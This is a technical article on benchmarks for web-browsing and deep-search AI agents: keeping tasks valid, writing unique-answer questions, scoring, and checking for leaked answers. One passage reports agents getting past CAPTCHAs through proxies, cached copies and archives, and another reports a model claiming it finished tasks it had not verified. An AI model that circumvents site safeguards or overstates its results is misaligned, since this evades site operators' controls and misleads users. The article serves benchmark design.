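> Using Booking.com, find a hotel in Bali with free Wi-Fi and air conditioning for two adults from [today + 20 days] to [today + 23 days]. Report the hotel's name and the total price.

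Akkil and colleagues' version does not include the number of guests, the three-night stay or the final sentence. A tester comparing several agents should fill in the dates once and give every agent the same text, because hotels have fewer free rooms at New Year than in early February.

Unlike the hotel search, WebVoyager's search for locksmiths in Texas City who are open now has an answer that depends on the time of day. Akkil and colleagues changed "now" to 10 a.m. The answer can still depend on the day, because a locksmith may be closed on Sundays, so a complete rewrite would name the day too. Words such as "latest" and "today" cause the same problem unless someone looks up the correct answer each time the test runs.

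Someone other than the author should then try the task using only the instruction, from the same country and in the same type of browser as the agent. This reveals missing requirements and features that no longer work. It also prevents arguments over which tasks are impossible. The makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. The makers of another agent, Skyvern, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one for at least 4.5 stars, so the agent no longer has to look through several pages of results. A record of a person completing the original task would have shown whether it needed changing.

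### Difficulty and shortcuts in Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues applied similar checks when they built Online-Mind2Web. They discarded ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked, and sites with strong bot protection. Of the 300 final tasks, 167 came unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 were rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 came from Mind2Web-Live, and 75 were new tasks on popular sites. The tasks cover 136 sites, compared with WebVoyager's 15.

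They set each task's difficulty by counting the steps a person needed. Tasks that took up to 5 steps were easy (83 tasks), those that took 6 to 10 were medium (143), and those that took 11 or more were hard (74). The count predicts how agents fare: the average success rate of six agents fell by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard. But the count reflects the site as it was when the person did the task. If a redesign combines three forms into one, a hard task may become a medium one without any change to its wording.

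A task can also have a shortcut even if it takes a person many steps. Xue and colleagues' naive search agent found one in 51% of its WebVoyager tasks and 22% of its Online-Mind2Web tasks. The Online-Mind2Web sample had almost equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, whereas the full benchmark has more medium ones. Adjusting for that difference gives about 23%.

The naive agent still solved nearly 50% of Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks and 18% of the medium ones, so the easy tasks are about as open to this shortcut as WebVoyager is overall.

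Any author can run the same check before publishing a task. If the naive agent succeeds, the author can require something that exists only after some interaction, such as a price for particular dates, or forbid the shortcut. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues started every agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google. An agent may ignore such an instruction, so blocking search engines in the harness is safer. The score then measures how well the agent operates the site, but it may understate how often the agent would succeed for a user who doesn't mind how it finds the answer.

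### What a redesign does to an agent

A task can remain possible after a redesign and still become harder for a particular agent. This may have happened to MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, which Pan and colleagues compared with GPT-4. On saved pages from 40 tasks, MindAct predicted 44.3% of the steps correctly and GPT-4 predicted 28.4%. On the live sites a year later, MindAct reached 25.5% of the milestones the researchers had set and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. Changes to the sites may have caused the reversal, but GPT-4 may also be better at finding its own route through a site, which the test on saved pages didn't allow.

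TimeWarp provides cleaner evidence, because Ishmam and Marino changed only the design. They tested 231 goals on all six versions of their sites. People completed 97.1% of the tasks. Depending on the design, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can read text and images, scored between 19.4% and 27.5% when given the accessibility tree and between 2.6% and 21.4% when given screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements.

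Training on a single design could also sharply lower a model's score on other designs. Before training, the text-only model Qwen-3 4B scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on a modern one. After training on the oldest design alone, it scored 23.0% there but only 9.7% on the modern one. When trained on five designs, it scored 29.7% on the sixth, which it had never seen. All of these models are small, so the leading agents may well handle redesigns better. Still, a redesign could explain a drop in an agent's score on a live benchmark, even if every task still works.

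Agents that learn from earlier visits have a further weakness. Some of them save procedures that worked, known as skills, and reuse them later. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four such methods on 355 tasks, using self-hosted copies of GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing system WordPress. The agents learned their skills on one version of each site, then attempted the same tasks on another version or theme. The researchers also added pop-ups that blocked the page until the agent dealt with them.

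With one of the methods, ASI, which stores skills as short programs, the results were:

| Site | Without blocking pop-ups | With blocking pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Version on which the agent learned | 53.65% | 24.43% |
| Changed version | 41.84% | 15.79% |

The pop-ups hurt performance more than the new version did, and the other three methods showed the same pattern on the original sites. Broken skills seem to explain little of the loss on the changed sites. Agents using ASI called a saved skill about 0.10 times per task there, and about 14% of those calls failed, so failed calls could have affected at most one or two tasks in a hundred. The agents made more calls on the original sites, 0.18 per task, so on the changed sites they may no longer have recognised when a skill applied. The new versions may also have been harder for the underlying models. Running the same agents without skills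 on both versions would help separate these explanations.

For a live benchmark, it makes sense to treat saved skills as part of an agent's set-up and to report when the agent learned them. An agent with newer skills may beat one with older skills only because the site has changed in the meantime.

### Location, banners and blocked access

Results can vary with the agent's location as well as the date. Pan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 from servers in three countries on the 104 tasks in their test set. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. From the UK it also took more than twice as many steps per milestone as from the US. They didn't isolate the cause, but consent banners and redirects to local versions of sites are likely candidates.

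Amazon also changes its language based on the visitor's location. Akkil and colleagues recommend running every test from one country, either on a server rented there or through a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from that country. Of the 11 WebVoyager evaluations they compared, only three included the tester's location, two in India and one in the US.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied what stops agents on tasks that ordinary people choose. Participants submitted 109 usable tasks, such as finding that day's last train from Cardiff to Barry Docks. Two models, picked at random from five, attempted each task in the same harness, and the participant marked the steps that went wrong. From these annotations, the researchers chose three problems to study further: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and going straight to a website instead of searching first.

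Repeated parsing errors were a more frequent complaint than CAPTCHAs or similar checks. In one grouping of 218 sets of comments, 51 involved parsing errors and 15 involved the checks. Another analysis found 29 cases of blocked access of any kind, including rate limits, which restrict how many requests a visitor can make. One agent hit a rate limit while looking for Amazon's list of best-selling fiction. It refreshed the page and tried again, but the error remained.

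To study banners, Anupam and colleagues gave each model 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. The four models that could see screenshots noticed the banner in 275 of 320 runs but closed it in only 35. Claude 3.7 noticed it in every run and closed it in six. Since every model had trouble closing the banner, the harness may be part of the cause, and Anupam and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they found may be specific to their system.

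The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, received only text. It never detected the banner, yet it reported completing 53.75% of the tasks, more than any other model. Anupam and colleagues treat this as misleading the user. However, they counted the tasks that models reported completing and didn't check whether the answers were right. A banner that covers a page in a screenshot may leave its text readable, so some of R1's answers could have been correct.

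Banners can also use up an agent's allowance of steps. In Xue and colleagues' tests, three of the six agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions and met unexpected pop-ups. Testers can measure how agents handle banners under equal conditions by using generated sites, such as the ones Yuan and colleagues deliberately add banners to.

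To study how agents respond to CAPTCHAs, Anupam and colleagues used 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents. Claude 3.7 switched to another website in 60% of tasks, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 5%. It tried Expedia's mobile version in 59% of tasks, a cached copy in 45% and another country's Expedia site in 29%, and occasionally a public proxy or the Internet Archive. Anupam and colleagues suggest that this variety makes o4-mini better at getting round CAPTCHAs, but they report only how often each method was tried, not how often it worked.

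These workarounds affect how a task should be worded. If the instruction requires Expedia, an agent that finds the same flight elsewhere fails. An agent that uses an old copy of Expedia is in a sense on the right site, but may report an outdated price. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to bypass CAPTCHAs. An instruction could therefore tell the agent to stop and report the obstacle, which would also make blocked runs easier to identify.

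The third problem, going straight to a website, hardly appeared in the follow-up test because the models nearly always searched Google first on its 100 trivia questions. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much harm the problem does.

### Scoring blocked attempts

Testers have three main ways to treat an attempt stopped by a CAPTCHA, rate limit or outage. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60, fails 25 through its own mistakes and is blocked on the other 15. It then retries the blocked tasks, gets past the block on 10 and completes 7 of those.

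| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocked attempts as failures | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Rerun them once, then count any still blocked as failures | 67 of 100 | 67% |
| Exclude them | 60 of 85 | 71% |

The same agent scores 11 points higher under the last rule than under the first. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 evaluations and found a stated rule for blocks in only three, all of which counted blocks as failures. Leaderboards that combine such results may therefore rank agents partly by unstated rules.

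Counting blocked visits as failures gives a fair estimate of what a user would experience, as long as the user's browser and connection resemble the tester's. It measures an agent's skill poorly, because a site may block one agent's server but not another's.

Excluding blocked tasks removes that penalty but can introduce a bias. Sites that block bots may also be harder to use than average, in which case the agent's score on the remaining tasks will be too high. Two agents may also be blocked on different tasks, so that their scores cover different sets of tasks. Comparing them only on tasks where neither was blocked fixes this mismatch but not the bias toward easier sites. Removing tasks in advance has a similar effect. Browser Use's reported 89% was for the 588 tasks left after its makers removed 55. If it had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81%.

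Reruns keep the task list intact, but they can give an agent extra chances. If a page loads slowly and the agent clicks too soon, a generous tester might blame the site and allow another attempt. Akkil and colleagues allow a retry only when the failure clearly has an external cause, and never for errors in reasoning or navigation or for bugs in the agent's software. They also let a person solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task requires. This takes labour and rules out fully automatic testing, but it comes closest to measuring navigation alone.

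If a tester publishes the numbers of completed, failed and blocked attempts, readers can calculate the score under rules other than the one the tester chose, though they can't calculate the effect of reruns.

### A maintenance routine

According to Akkil and colleagues, WebVoyager hasn't been actively maintained, so later users each made their own repairs. The following routine combines practices from several benchmarks.

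1. **Save a working example with each task.** When a person first completes the task, the tester records the clicks, the pages, the result, the date and the country. Pan and colleagues use a browser extension for this.

2. **Replay the recordings on a schedule and before every major test.** Pan and colleagues' software repeats the recorded clicks and reports any that no longer work, and a person then examines those tasks. In three months they had to repair or delete 18 of their 542 tasks, and each took about half as much human work as writing it had. A monthly check of a benchmark that size would turn up about six tasks.

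3. **Check the results as well as the clicks.** Every click can still work while the answer changes. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, measured this on online tools that agents call directly instead of through web pages. When they repeated recorded calls, 33% of those that completed gave identical results, 67% gave different ones, and only 0.4% had clearly broken. Websites may drift at other rates, but a check that looks only for errors could miss most of the changes there too.

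4. **Repair, replace or retire each faulty task.** A new route needs only a new recording. If the task has become impossible, Xue and colleagues promise a replacement of similar difficulty, and so does *Mind2Web 2*, whose makers also ask users to report problems. The person who checks the replacement should count the steps again.

5. **Publish each change as a new version and correct the old scores.** Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing impossible tasks and recalculating all earlier results without them, which requires testers to publish a result for every task. Replacements are more awkward, because older agents have never attempted them and some are no longer available to test. Reporting a separate score for the tasks that have stayed the same since the first version allows at least a partial comparison.

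## Writing deep-search questions and grading the answers

Deep-search questions depend less on any one site than navigation tasks do, but they are harder to write. The answer must take a long search to find but only a few minutes to check, and it must be the only one that fits. Most writers therefore start from a fact they already know and write an "inverted question", which describes the fact so indirectly that a search engine can't match the description to a page.

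### Working backwards from a fact

Suppose a question writer chooses Ilse Varga, an invented novelist, as the answer. The writer lists facts about Varga that are each also true of many other novelists. Varga worked as a vet, published a first novel after turning 50, had a parent who worked on the railways, and set a book on an island with fewer than 500 residents. The writer then asks which novelist fits all four descriptions.

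Suppose also that 50,000 novelists have enough written about them online to count as candidates. Each added clue shrinks the pool:

| Clue added | Share of novelists who fit it | Other novelists who fit all clues so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as a vet | 1% | 500 |
| First novel after 50 | 10% | 50 |
| Parent worked on the railways | 2% | 1 |
| Set a book on a tiny island | 1% | 0.01 |

If the clues are independent of one another, the expected number of accidental matches among N candidates is

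E = (N − 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the share of candidates who fit one clue. The chance that nobody else fits is roughly e^(−E). With three clues, E is 1 and the chance of a unique answer is only 37%. The fourth clue lowers E to 0.01 and raises the chance to 99%.

But real clues are often related. For example, vets may start writing late and set their books in remote places. If 40% of the vets started after 50 and 10% of them wrote about a tiny island, E would be 0.4 and the chance of a unique answer would fall to 67%. A writer who multiplies rough percentages can easily be too confident that the answer is unique.

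With these numbers, the question is hard to answer but easy to check. An agent that can list all the vets, and needs about one page to rule out each wrong one, reads about 250 pages on average before it reaches Varga. Someone who already has the name needs only four pages, one per clue. But question writers have to look for shortcuts, such as a blog post about vets who wrote island novels, which would leave the agent with only about six names to check.

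Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, turned this method into a formal rule for writing the questions on which they trained two search agents. For each clue i, Cᵢ is the set of candidates that fit it, t is the intended candidate, and f(x) is the answer that candidate x would give. A question with M clues, where M is 3 or 4, must satisfy

|f(Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ)| ≥ 2 for every pair of clues, and C₁ ∩ … ∩ C_M = {t}.

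In words, any two clues must leave at least two possible answers, and all the clues together must leave one candidate. The rule counts both answers and candidates because two candidates can share an answer. If the question asked for the novelist's birthplace and two remaining novelists came from the same town, an agent could answer correctly without knowing which of them was meant. The rule guarantees that every clue is necessary when there are three clues, but not when there are four, because three of them may be enough.

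Chen, Yuan and colleagues then blur the clues by replacing names with descriptions, and exact dates and places with broader ranges. A blurred clue is harder to search for, but it fits more candidates. If "worked as a vet" becomes "worked with animals" and four times as many novelists fit, the expected number of accidental matches also quadruples, so the writer has to check again that the answer is unique.

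### Testing a draft

Writers who already know the answer to a question can't easily judge how hard it is to find. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each draft question for *BrowseComp-ZH*, a set of questions about the Chinese-language web. The writers tried three combinations of keywords on each of three search engines and revised the question if the answer appeared on a first page of results. They also gave each question to GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search, and made it harder if both found the answer easily.

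This produced 480 drafts. Other annotators then had ten minutes per question to find the answer with search engines alone. They succeeded on 76, which the team dropped. Several of the best AI agents attempted the remaining 404, and annotators checked whether any agent's answer differed from the writer's but still met every condition. They found such an answer for 115 questions (28%). The team removed these too, because each question was meant to have a single answer. Some of the 289 questions left may still have a second answer, because the annotators checked only alternatives that an agent had proposed.

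Chen, Yuan and colleagues use agents for both kinds of test. One agent receives only the question and attempts it repeatedly, and the question passes if the agent's success rate stays below a set threshold. Another searches for rival answers before it sees the intended one, so the intended answer can't bias its search. If a question fails, their software weakens a clue that gives too much away or restores a missing detail, and discards the question if it still fails after a limited number of repairs. They claim only that an answer is unique among the candidates they inspected, which is about as much as anyone can guarantee on the open web.

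### BrowseComp and its launch results

OpenAI's BrowseComp set the pattern for these question sets. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote its questions. The writer chose a person, place or thing, then a set of properties that together identified it. The question had to be one that another person could not answer within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent Deep Research also had to fail to answer it.

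The ten-minute limit sets only a minimum difficulty, so the questions that pass could take a person anywhere from 11 minutes to a whole day. At launch, most systems answered fewer than 10% of the questions, and the best, which used specialised methods and a great deal of computation, answered about 50%. The writers kept only questions that the models used for selection had failed, so low scores for those models are partly a result of the selection.

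Allabadi and colleagues tested three other systems, one open-source, one from Anthropic and one from Google, on 60 BrowseComp questions. None of them answered any correctly. The open-source system sent one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. When Allabadi and colleagues made it split the question into parts and keep searching, it answered six correctly. A sample of 60 is too small for fine comparisons, and a system that scores zero on it could still have a true success rate of around 5%. These results are now out of date, as the leading models answer about 90% of BrowseComp correctly.

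### Separating the agent from its search engine

An agent's BrowseComp score depends on its search engine as well as its model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates their effects by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

To build the collection, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for any that was missing. After this review, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. To add distracting documents, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and saved the pages that Google returned. On average, a question has about 6 documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

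Every model could then run with the same retriever, the software that picks documents for a query. One retriever, BM25, is an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural model that ranks them by how close their meaning is to the query's. In another test, two of the models received all the evidence documents at once, so they didn't have to search.

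| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | With the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

A better retriever more than doubled GPT-4.1's score without any change to the model. If the test had used the live web, a reader could have mistaken that gain for an improvement in the agent. The last column shows that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B could usually work out the answer once they had the right pages, and lost most of their points while searching.

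This set-up also has limits. The 830 questions are probably easier than the full set, because the team dropped questions whose evidence it couldn't assemble. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The collection consists entirely of pages related to the questions, whereas on the web such pages are a tiny minority. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this by enlarging the collection to about 9.8 million documents. With the neural retriever, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, and another weak model's fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. They conclude that the smaller collection is adequate, but they didn't repeat the test with a strong agent.

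### What the questions measure

Searching more helps agents answer correctly. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests with the neural retriever, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and answered 13.4% correctly. At its highest setting, it made about 24 searches and answered 34.6% correctly. On BrowseComp-ZH, search products that could search repeatedly, such as Deep Research (42.9%) and Doubao's deep-search mode (26.0%), beat those that searched once, such as Kimi (8.0%). These products also run on different models, so the number of searches can't explain the whole gap.

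Rewording the query matters at least as much as searching repeatedly. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave BM25 the full text of each question, its top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the same retriever and made about 23 searches per question. Those searches returned about 116 results in total, which contained 61.7% of the evidence documents.

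*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents search extensively but struggle to turn a complex request into a good query. However, its error counts for BrowseComp suggest that choosing the right tool is a bigger problem. The paper counts 434 cases in which the tool didn't suit the purpose, compared with 114 irrelevant or badly formed queries.

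The agent also has to combine the clues and decide when it has enough evidence to stop. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) examined the 335 BrowseComp questions that a group of cooperating GPT-5 agents got wrong. In 195 of them (58%), the correct answer had appeared in the trajectory. In a sample of 40 confident wrong answers of this kind, the system had found both the right and wrong candidates but chosen the wrong one. Some of the 195 matches may be coincidences, since a short answer such as a year can appear on an unrelated page. Even so, many failures seem to come from checking candidates badly.

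This is consistent with the finding that GPT-4.1 answers 93.5% of questions when it has the evidence. GPT-4.1 received only documents that supported the right answer, while the GPT-5 agents also had to reject plausible wrong answers. Errors of judgement may also make up a larger share of agents' remaining mistakes as they get better at finding pages.

### What the questions leave out

Inverted questions don't require an agent to operate websites. They are also usually text-only and unambiguous, with one short answer that a page states outright. Later question sets each drop one or more of these simplifications.

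**Images.** *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions that include pictures and require evidence from both text and images. An agent may have to crop a photograph, search for the cropped part and compare the result with a picture on another page. Each question has a list of sub-goals, and the process score is the share the agent reaches. People with PhD-level expertise, working for up to 30 minutes per question, answered 68.0% of the questions correctly and reached 82.9% of the sub-goals. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered only 39.1% correctly but reached 66.1% of the sub-goals, so it often reached many of a question's sub-goals and still gave a wrong answer.

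Some questions ask for a complete list, such as every clinical trial of a certain vaccine. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 prompts in 17 fields, and many of them are of this kind. They make it much harder for an agent to know when to stop searching. An agent looking for one person can check a candidate against the clues in the question and finish, but an agent that has found seven trials can't tell from those seven whether there is an eighth.

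The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave exactly the right set of answers for 66.1% of the prompts. Some failures had little to do with searching. GPT-5 Pro once found the spreadsheet it needed but stopped after reporting that it couldn't open Excel files in that chat. The Gemini agent encountered the same data, moved on to other sources and got part of the answer.

**Breadth.** *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks that are easy in principle but very long. In each of the 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, the agent must compile a table of facts about many things, such as the entry requirements of a group of universities. The team dropped any task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages.

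The best system completed 5.1% of the tables without an error. People working alone managed 20%, although several people who check one another's work can get close to 100%. These scores are low largely because a single wrong cell fails the whole table. One table has 533 rows and five columns, so an agent that gets each of its 2,665 cells right 99.9% of the time has only a 7% chance of getting them all right. Wong and colleagues found that agents' scores for individual cells could approach 80% with enough retries. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines breadth with facts that are hard to find, and agents averaged 2.39% on it.

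People often leave details out of their requests or get them wrong. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built DiscoBench from 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. For example, a request might mention "the island's ferry terminal" when the island has an old one and a new one. The agent can search, answer, or question a simulated user, who then reveals a clue.

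The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguities. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 81.0%. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed early and 51.9% for those that searched a lot and then guessed. Asking works so well partly because the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity, whereas real users may not know which terminal they mean.

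Telling the models that a request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. It improved their ability to spot ambiguity more than it improved their final answers.

**Derivation.** An analyst often needs a number that no page contains. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 tasks. Each is a grid of eight entities, such as competing companies, by eight quantities, for 6,400 cells in all. Only one quantity in eight can be looked up directly. The agent has to calculate, reconcile or project the others, and sometimes the right answer is that nobody has published the figure.

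GPT-5.5 came first with 33.4%. Annotators classified 500 failed cells and attributed only 12–14% of them to a missing source, so Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Strong models more often found the right numbers but combined them wrongly, for instance by applying one division's profit margin to the whole company's revenue. Weaker models tended to give a precise figure where none existed.

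But the models averaged only 32.8% on the cells that just needed looking up, not far above the 26.1% on cells that needed a calculation. They also had 30 minutes for 64 cells, about 28 seconds each, and any cell still empty at the end scored zero, so the time limit may account for some of the low scores.

The best results at publication were as follows. The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the scoring rules differ.

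| Question set | Size | What it adds to BrowseComp | Best result at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 questions | Fixed documents | 70.1% correct |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 questions | The Chinese-language web | 42.9% correct |
| BrowseComp-V³ | 300 questions | Images | 39.1% correct |
| DeepSearchQA | 900 prompts | Complete sets of answers | 66.1% exactly right |
| WideSearch | 200 tables | Breadth | 5.1% without an error |
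| DiscoBench | 211 questions | Requests that need clarification | 43.1% correct |
| DeepWeb-Bench | 100 grids | Derivation from several sources | 33.4% of available credit |

None of these sets tests whether an agent can write a good report. Wong and colleagues treat report writing as a separate kind of task because it requires subjective judgements about logic, depth and insight.

### Grading a short answer

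Requiring an exact text match would reject "3 May 1962" when the reference answer is "May 3, 1962", so BrowseComp uses a language model to compare answers. Under the instructions, which Zhou, Leon and colleagues reprint, the grader must extract the final answer from the response, or record that there is none, and decide whether it matches the reference. Small numerical differences are acceptable. The grader must not solve the question itself or argue for a different answer.

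Grading an answer is much easier than judging a whole trajectory, but some cases are borderline. *ArcticSwarm* classes some wrong answers as near misses, including misspellings and years that are off by up to five. A misspelt surname may still identify the right person, but a year that is off by one is usually wrong. The question writer can prevent some disputes by stating the form of the answer, for example "the year in which the first edition appeared".

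BrowseComp also asks the agent how confident it is, as a percentage. To measure whether the confidence is justified, Zhou, Leon and colleagues sort the answers into five bands by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of answers in band i and N is the total. If an agent claims 90% confidence on every answer and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 30 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, the error was 9 points for Deep Research and 73 for GPT-4o without browsing. That matters to a user, who can't look up the reference answer and has to decide whether to trust the reply.

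### Grading lists and tables

For a list, the usual measures are precision, the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This equals 2c ÷ (s + g), where c is the number of correct items submitted, s the number submitted and g the number in the reference list. Suppose the reference list has eight items:

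| Agent's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 items, all correct | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 items, 7 correct | 70% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| 9 items, 8 correct | 88.9% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 40 items, 8 correct | 20% | 100% | 33.3% |

None of these lists is exactly right, so all four would score zero under a strict rule. Gupta and colleagues report both measures, and the choice of measure can change the ranking. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got more sets exactly right than Gemini 3 Pro (59.4% against 56.6%, a difference within the margin of error), but Gemini had the higher average F1 (76.9% against 73.2%). Someone who wants a first draft to check by hand might therefore prefer Gemini, while the strict score matters more if the list will be used unchecked.

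F1 penalises the 40-item list but rewards moderate guessing, although Gupta and colleagues also say that it strictly penalises agents that submit many guesses. Adding an item that has probability p of being correct raises the expected value of 2c by 2p and raises s + g by 1, so it increases the expected F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. An agent whose list has an F1 of 80% gains, on average, by adding any item that is more than 40% likely to be correct. It therefore helps that Gupta and colleagues separately count responses that contain every correct item plus at least one wrong one. These made up 10.3% of the Gemini Deep Research Agent's responses.

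DeepSearchQA uses a language model to match items, so "Holland" can count as "the Netherlands". Agents also have to recognise when two names refer to the same country, because listing both makes the list longer without adding a correct item.

When the answer is a table, graders can also choose which unit to score. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) explains that WideSearch reports an F1 score for individual items, another for whole rows, and the share of tables that are entirely correct. Suppose an agent returns all 20 rows of a five-column table, with one wrong cell in each of five rows. Its item F1 is 95% and its row F1 is 75%, but the table counts as a failure on the third measure.

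Xie and colleagues give partial credit for each cell of their grids. An answer scores 1 if the value and its derivation are within tolerance, 0.5 if it is partly right, 0.25 if it is marginally relevant, and 0 otherwise. Where no figure exists, the agent gets full marks for saying so with a justification and nothing for a precise number. This discourages agents from inventing figures. As with WebShop's partial scores, though, an average of 33% could mean that a third of the cells were fully right or that two-thirds were half right.

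GPT-5.5 graded the answers in that benchmark and was also the top-ranked model. On a sample of 200 cells, its marks agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but GPT-5.5 could still have a small bias towards its own answers.

### Wrong, multiple and outdated answers

All these methods assume that the reference answer is right, but Chen, Ma and colleagues found that some of BrowseComp's are not. One question treated two people with the same name as one person who wrote a book and later returned to acting. In 13 other questions, the reference answer was unclear in form or was only one of several valid answers. One of these asked for the username of a story's author, but the story credited three authors.

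The team removed the flawed questions it found, but others got through. *FineVerify* (2026) reports 10 errors in a sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Some questions contradicted their own evidence, and others had more than one valid answer. Two reviewers had to agree on each error, and they examined only cases that software had flagged, so the error rate in that sample is at least 5%. An agent that answered every question correctly would lose some points where the reference answer was faulty.

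Discarding the draft questions that current models answer correctly raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts have a wrong reference answer, and the writers discard every question on which a model's answer matches the reference. If the model solves 70% of the 970 sound questions, 291 of those remain. Nearly all the faulty ones remain too, because the model can match a wrong reference only by making the same mistake. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 9%.

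Writers can guard against this by having someone else work out the answer without seeing the reference. Gupta and colleagues had three reviewers do so for each prompt, then resolved any disagreement by correcting the reference or dropping the prompt. After the test, testers can also review questions on which several strong agents agree with one another but not with the reference. If the agents' answer is valid, testers can accept it as well or retire the question, and should then regrade every agent.

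Some correct answers become wrong over time. The answer to "How many novels has Varga published?" will change if Varga publishes another, but the answer to "How many novels had Varga published by the end of 2024?" should not. To avoid this problem, Gupta and colleagues tie their prompts to a date or a fixed source, and Wong and colleagues accept only tasks whose answers stay the same over time. As a result, neither set tests whether an agent can find today's news.

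Adding a date doesn't keep the evidence available, however. The only page that gives Varga's parent's occupation may disappear, and then nobody could verify the answer, even though it would still be true. A fixed collection of documents prevents this. For questions on the live web, Gupta and colleagues expect to need periodic manual reviews. These reviews go faster if the question writer has kept the sources for each answer, as Xie and colleagues do, and noted whether the sources agree.

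## Separating search from memory and leaked answers

An agent can answer even a well-written deep-search question without doing the search its writer intended. With the question about the invented novelist Ilse Varga, the model may have read about her career during training and recognise the description. Or someone may have posted the benchmark question and its answer online, and the model may have seen that copy in training or the agent may find it during the test. In all three cases, the grader sees the same correct name that the intended search would have produced.

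### A test for each route

A tester can find out how much a model already knows by asking it the same questions without search tools, which is called a closed-book test. This test is most useful when the tester keeps the result for each question. Suppose a model correctly answers 250 of 1,000 questions without tools and 700 with them, including 230 of those 250. With tools, it then answered 470 of the 750 questions it couldn't answer from memory, or 63%. That is a better measure of its searching than the overall 70%, although those 750 questions are probably harder than average. To compare several models, the tester can use only the questions that none of them answered correctly closed-book.

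A closed-book score can't show whether the model knew about Varga or had memorised the question. Developers can search their training data for the question's text, and many benchmark files contain a "canary string", a unique code that makes copies easy to find and exclude. Neither method is reliable. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports copies of two benchmarks from which third parties had removed the canary string. A text search can miss reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

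Outside testers usually can't see the training data, so they have to compare scores. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) compares scores on questions about facts from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A sharp fall after the cutoff shows that the earlier score depended on training, but a model would also do worse on new facts if its training data contained no benchmark questions. To isolate memorised questions, a tester could write a second question about each answer, using different clues. A model that has learned facts about Varga should do about as well on both versions, while one that memorised the published question should do worse on the unpublished version. This test needs many pairs, because any one of the new questions may be harder than the original.

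If the agent found the answer during the test, the evidence is in its trajectory. The tester can look there for pages that contain both the question and its answer, block them, and run the question again.

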